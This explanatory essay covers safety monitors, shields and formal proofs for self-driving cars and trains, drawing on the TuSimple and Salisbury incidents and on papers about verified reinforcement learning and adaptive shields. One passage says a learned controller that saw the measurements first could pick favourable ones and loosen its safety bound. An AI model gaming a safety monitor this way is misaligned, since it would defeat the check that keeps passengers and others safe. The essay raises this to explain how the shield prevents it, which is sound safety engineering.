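On 6 April 2022, a self-driving lorry developed by TuSimple turned sharply left on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona, and scraped a concrete barrier. No one was hurt. The Wall Street Journal saw an internal company report. According to its article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it, and the system then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 25 m/s, a lorry travels 3.75 km in that time.

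According to Heavy Duty Trucking, TuSimple blamed human error, saying that the computer had not been initialised and that nobody should have tried to activate the system. TuSimple also said that the federal regulator had cleared it without penalties, according to The Truckers Report. But a mistake in the start-up procedure should not be enough to make a lorry turn, and the internal report also said that the system should have erased the old command.

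An expiry time would have stopped this command. Each message would carry the time of the measurements it was based on, and the enforcement point would reject the message if those measurements were more than, say, half a second old. This requires the sender and receiver to have synchronised clocks.

Much shorter delays matter when the margin is small. In the braking example on a dry road, zero acceleration leaves 1.7 m to spare, which the car covers in 0.08 s. If every command takes effect 0.1 s after the measurement, the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The check can allow for the delay by using the car's position predicted for when the command takes effect. It would then use a distance to the obstacle of 43 m instead of 45 m and reject zero acceleration.

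### Brakes that deliver less than the model assumes

Friction limits how hard any wheeled vehicle can brake. On level ground, the greatest deceleration is about μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s², as in the braking example, requires a μ of at least 0.61.

Trains have much less grip. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2007) gives a typical μ of at least 0.20 for dry rails, 0.10 in wet weather and less than 0.03 in the worst conditions. An emergency brake that should deliver 1.2 m/s² needs a μ of at least 0.12.

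On 31 October 2021, a train approaching a junction near Salisbury, England, did not have enough grip. The driver braked, and about 12 seconds later applied emergency braking. As the train neared the red signal, an automatic protection system also commanded emergency braking, according to an early account from RAIB. This system works like a safety filter with full braking as the fallback. Its command was correct, but the wheels slid, and the train passed the signal and hit the side of another train at about 52 mph (23 m/s). The driver and thirteen passengers needed hospital treatment.

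RAIB's *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023) attributes the low grip to crushed leaves on the rails, made worse by drizzle just before the train arrived. The driver also braked too late for the conditions, though he started roughly 1.7 km before the point of collision. A train that actually slowed at 1.2 m/s² from the line's limit of 90 mph would have stopped in about 670 m.

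The speed measurement became less reliable at the same time, because the train's recorder calculated speed from the rotation of one pair of wheels, and a sliding wheel turns too slowly. A check that used this signal would have underestimated the speed and overestimated how well the brakes worked. Engineers who treat the two errors as independent would miss this combination.

### A hazard outside the rule

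The signals before the junction could satisfy a rule about minimum braking distance and still create a hazard. The driver got his first warning 3.1 km before the red signal, several times the distance his train would need to stop on clean rails. Rail Engineer's *Collision at Salisbury Tunnel Junction October 2021* explains that this was too far, because drivers who braked at the first warning could stop short of the signal or lose time. They therefore delayed braking and had to judge for themselves when to start. That evening, the driver planned to start braking when he reached a fallen tree he had seen earlier, but he missed it in the dark.

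A minimum distance gives a train room to stop but does not address the risk that a driver will wait too long to brake because there is so much room. Later standards recognise this risk, but nobody was required to change the older signalling at Salisbury.

Checking a rule more carefully won't reveal a hazard that the rule leaves out. The braking inequality, for instance, has no term for a lorry behind the car, so a theorem prover can't detect that full braking might cause a rear-end collision. Engineers have to look for such hazards in accident reports, near misses and tests.

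### Worst-case numbers and bounds on perception

The simplest protection against a wrong parameter is to assume the worst case. If the check assumes braking at 4 m/s², it permits zero acceleration at 20 m/s only when the obstacle is at least 60 m away, instead of 43.3 m. If it assumes 1 m/s² to allow for ice, the distance is 210 m, and the car must keep that distance even on a dry road in summer. A train that always assumed a μ of 0.03 would have to allow about 2.7 km to stop from 90 mph, which would greatly reduce the number of trains a line could carry.

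The check can account for measurement errors in the same way. If the distance may be wrong by up to 2 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, the check uses 43 m and 20.5 m/s, and the largest permitted acceleration drops from +0.92 to about −1.3 m/s². The proof holds as long as the errors stay within these bounds.

Engineers have to establish the error bounds by testing the sensors, and a bound that holds for 99.9 per cent of measurements isn't reliable enough. If the check runs ten times a second, such a bound fails once every 100 seconds on average. Averaging several measurements reduces random errors, but in fog every measurement may be wrong in the same direction. A 2 m margin also doesn't help if the cameras miss an obstacle entirely.

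### Monitors that test the model

A system can also check for signs that its model is wrong, as ModelPlex's model monitors do. In the wet-road example, such a monitor raises an alarm after half a second of full braking, because the car has slowed less than the model predicts. The alarm comes too late to prevent the crash, because the car needs 40.5 m to stop and has only 25.5 m left.

The monitor couldn't have raised the alarm earlier, because a car that holds its speed behaves the same on both roads. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the wet road allows it. The car can detect that full braking is weak only by braking hard or by getting the information from another source, such as a rain sensor or a vehicle ahead.

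The monitor's tolerance is also hard to set, because a tight one lets sensor noise cause constant alarms and a loose one misses a slow loss of grip. A monitor is most useful while the car can still respond, which again requires a margin in the original limit.

### Learning with several candidate models

A check can also start with several models and rule some out while driving. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that begins with a list of candidate models. Each candidate comes with a proof, a monitor for actions and a monitor for the model itself. In every control period, the program does the following:

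1. It deletes every candidate that can't explain the last movement.
2. It permits only the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. The learning algorithm chooses one of these actions.

Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² under one candidate and 4 m/s² under the other. With the obstacle 70 m away, zero acceleration is safe under both, since the car needs at most 60 m to stop. If the car then brakes fully and slows by 2 m/s in half a second, the program deletes the 6 m/s² candidate. If it slows by 3 m/s, the program deletes the 4 m/s² candidate and the limit becomes less strict.

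Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. The program never deletes the accurate model, because its predictions always match what happens, and every action the program permits is safe under that model. The proof also requires that at least one action is safe under all the remaining models.

A more active version favours actions for which the candidates make different predictions. If such an action is always available and safe, the program eventually deletes every wrong candidate with probability 1. In a car, this could mean braking hard just to test the road, which might bother passengers and the driver behind.

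The method may also fail badly if no candidate is right. If the road allows braking at only 3 m/s², full braking contradicts both candidates and the program deletes them. The published algorithm then permits every action, because no candidate is left to check actions against. The theorem excludes this case, but a real car needs a fallback for it. A change in the road causes a similar problem. After hard braking on a dry stretch, the program deletes the cautious candidate, which is then missing when the car reaches a wet stretch.

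Fulton and Platzer also show how to produce the candidates using a "verification-preserving model update", which changes the equations, the control program and the proof together. For instance, an update might add a disturbance to the car's motion and strengthen the braking condition to match.

They tested the method on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the effect of each command. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes and earned more reward than their earlier method, Justified Speculative Control, which lifts its limits when the model fails. The experiment supports the theorem's logic, but the candidate models included the accurate one by design.

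### Adaptive shields

A finite list works poorly for a quantity such as braking power, which can take any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with bounds that tighten during operation. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves that the shield is safe whenever the bounds on those quantities hold. At run time, a program estimates the bounds from noisy measurements.

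In one of their train models, the command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is sure to brake at no less than

(lowest possible θ) · B − (highest possible φ)

For a car with B = 6, a lowest θ of 2/3 and no φ, this is 4 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 50 m. If measurements raise the lowest θ to 0.9, the figure becomes 5.4 m/s² and the distance falls to 37 m. The expert proves the formula once, so the program only needs to insert new numbers.

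The statistics need more care. Suppose the program measures an unknown quantity n times, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An upper bound that fails with probability ε is

average measurement + z · σ/√n

where z depends on ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. With σ = 0.2 m/s², one measurement adds a margin of 1.1 m/s², while a hundred measurements add only 0.11.

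Each new estimate uses up some of a fixed safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designers accept. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds and makes no new estimates. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 minus the budget.

The learned controller may influence when to spend the budget and which measurements to average, but it can't see the measurements' values before it decides. Otherwise it could select the most favourable ones and obtain an overly optimistic bound. For the same reason, the program never reuses a measurement in a later control period.

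Another model, for a track of unknown slope, assumes that the effect of the slope changes by at most k per metre. The program can still use a measurement from 100 m back, but it adds 100k to the bound, or 0.1 m/s² when k = 0.001.

Feng and colleagues trained controllers in simulation with an adaptive shield, a fixed shield, or no shield. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
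|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, during training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered between about half and all of the reward lost with the fixed shield. It helped most in the bridge task, where the robot has to get close to the river with its lamp on before it can see the bridge, which the robot never learned to do with the fixed shield.

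The extra time and effort seem acceptable. The shield took at most 15 per cent of training time, or about 2.4 milliseconds per step. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, the theorem prover handled 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The simulations matched the models, so the absence of crashes is little evidence about the model gap. The budget was 0.001 for the train on one route and 10⁻⁷ per episode elsewhere, so crashes should have been extremely rare. A fleet that makes a million trips a day would also need a small budget, because even at 10⁻⁷ per trip the theorem would permit one failure every ten days on average.

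The assumptions are also hard to meet on a slippery road. The first train model treats θ as a constant, and its bounds can only tighten. A train that measured strong braking on clean rails would keep that estimate when it reached wet leaves. The slope model allows for change, but friction can drop within a few metres, so k would have to be so large that old measurements would be almost useless. Designers must also know the size and distribution of the sensor noise. Adaptive shields look most promising for quantities that stay constant or change slowly, such as the load on a lorry or the wear of its brakes.

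### Can a proof cover a physical system?

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed basing the safety of AI systems on proofs of this kind, an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. For a car, these could be the equations of motion, the rule that the car never reaches the obstacle, and a theorem prover.

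Critics answer that the proof applies only to a model of the vehicle and the road. Andrew Dickson argued in the same year that guarantees about physical behaviour can apply at best to rough approximations over short periods. Each assumption could itself be proved, but only from further assumptions about tyres, sensors or weather, so someone eventually has to check some of them by measurement.

The proponents acknowledge this and explicitly state their guarantee relative to the world model. Fulton and Platzer write that safety guarantees always refer to a model, and conclude that engineers must be able to understand it. They favor proofs because written assumptions can be examined, unlike those hidden in a neural network. Feng and colleagues apply the same standard to a rival method that models unknown forces with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique, objecting that its guarantees depend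 on assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally".

The disagreement is therefore about whether people can write down the important assumptions and test them. For braking, the proponents have a good case, because the assumption is a single number, such as a minimum deceleration of 4 m/s², that a track test can measure. If a fleet brakes fully 30,000 times and never falls below 4 m/s², the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 full brakings will fall short on roads like those the fleet has used.

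For perception, the critics have the better argument. "Every obstacle within 60 m appears in the state" is easy to write, but nobody can list all the objects, lighting and weather it has to cover. A proof about braking doesn't establish that claim, so it has to be tested on real roads. Tesla's system missed a white trailer there, even though the trailer was an ordinary vehicle in good light.
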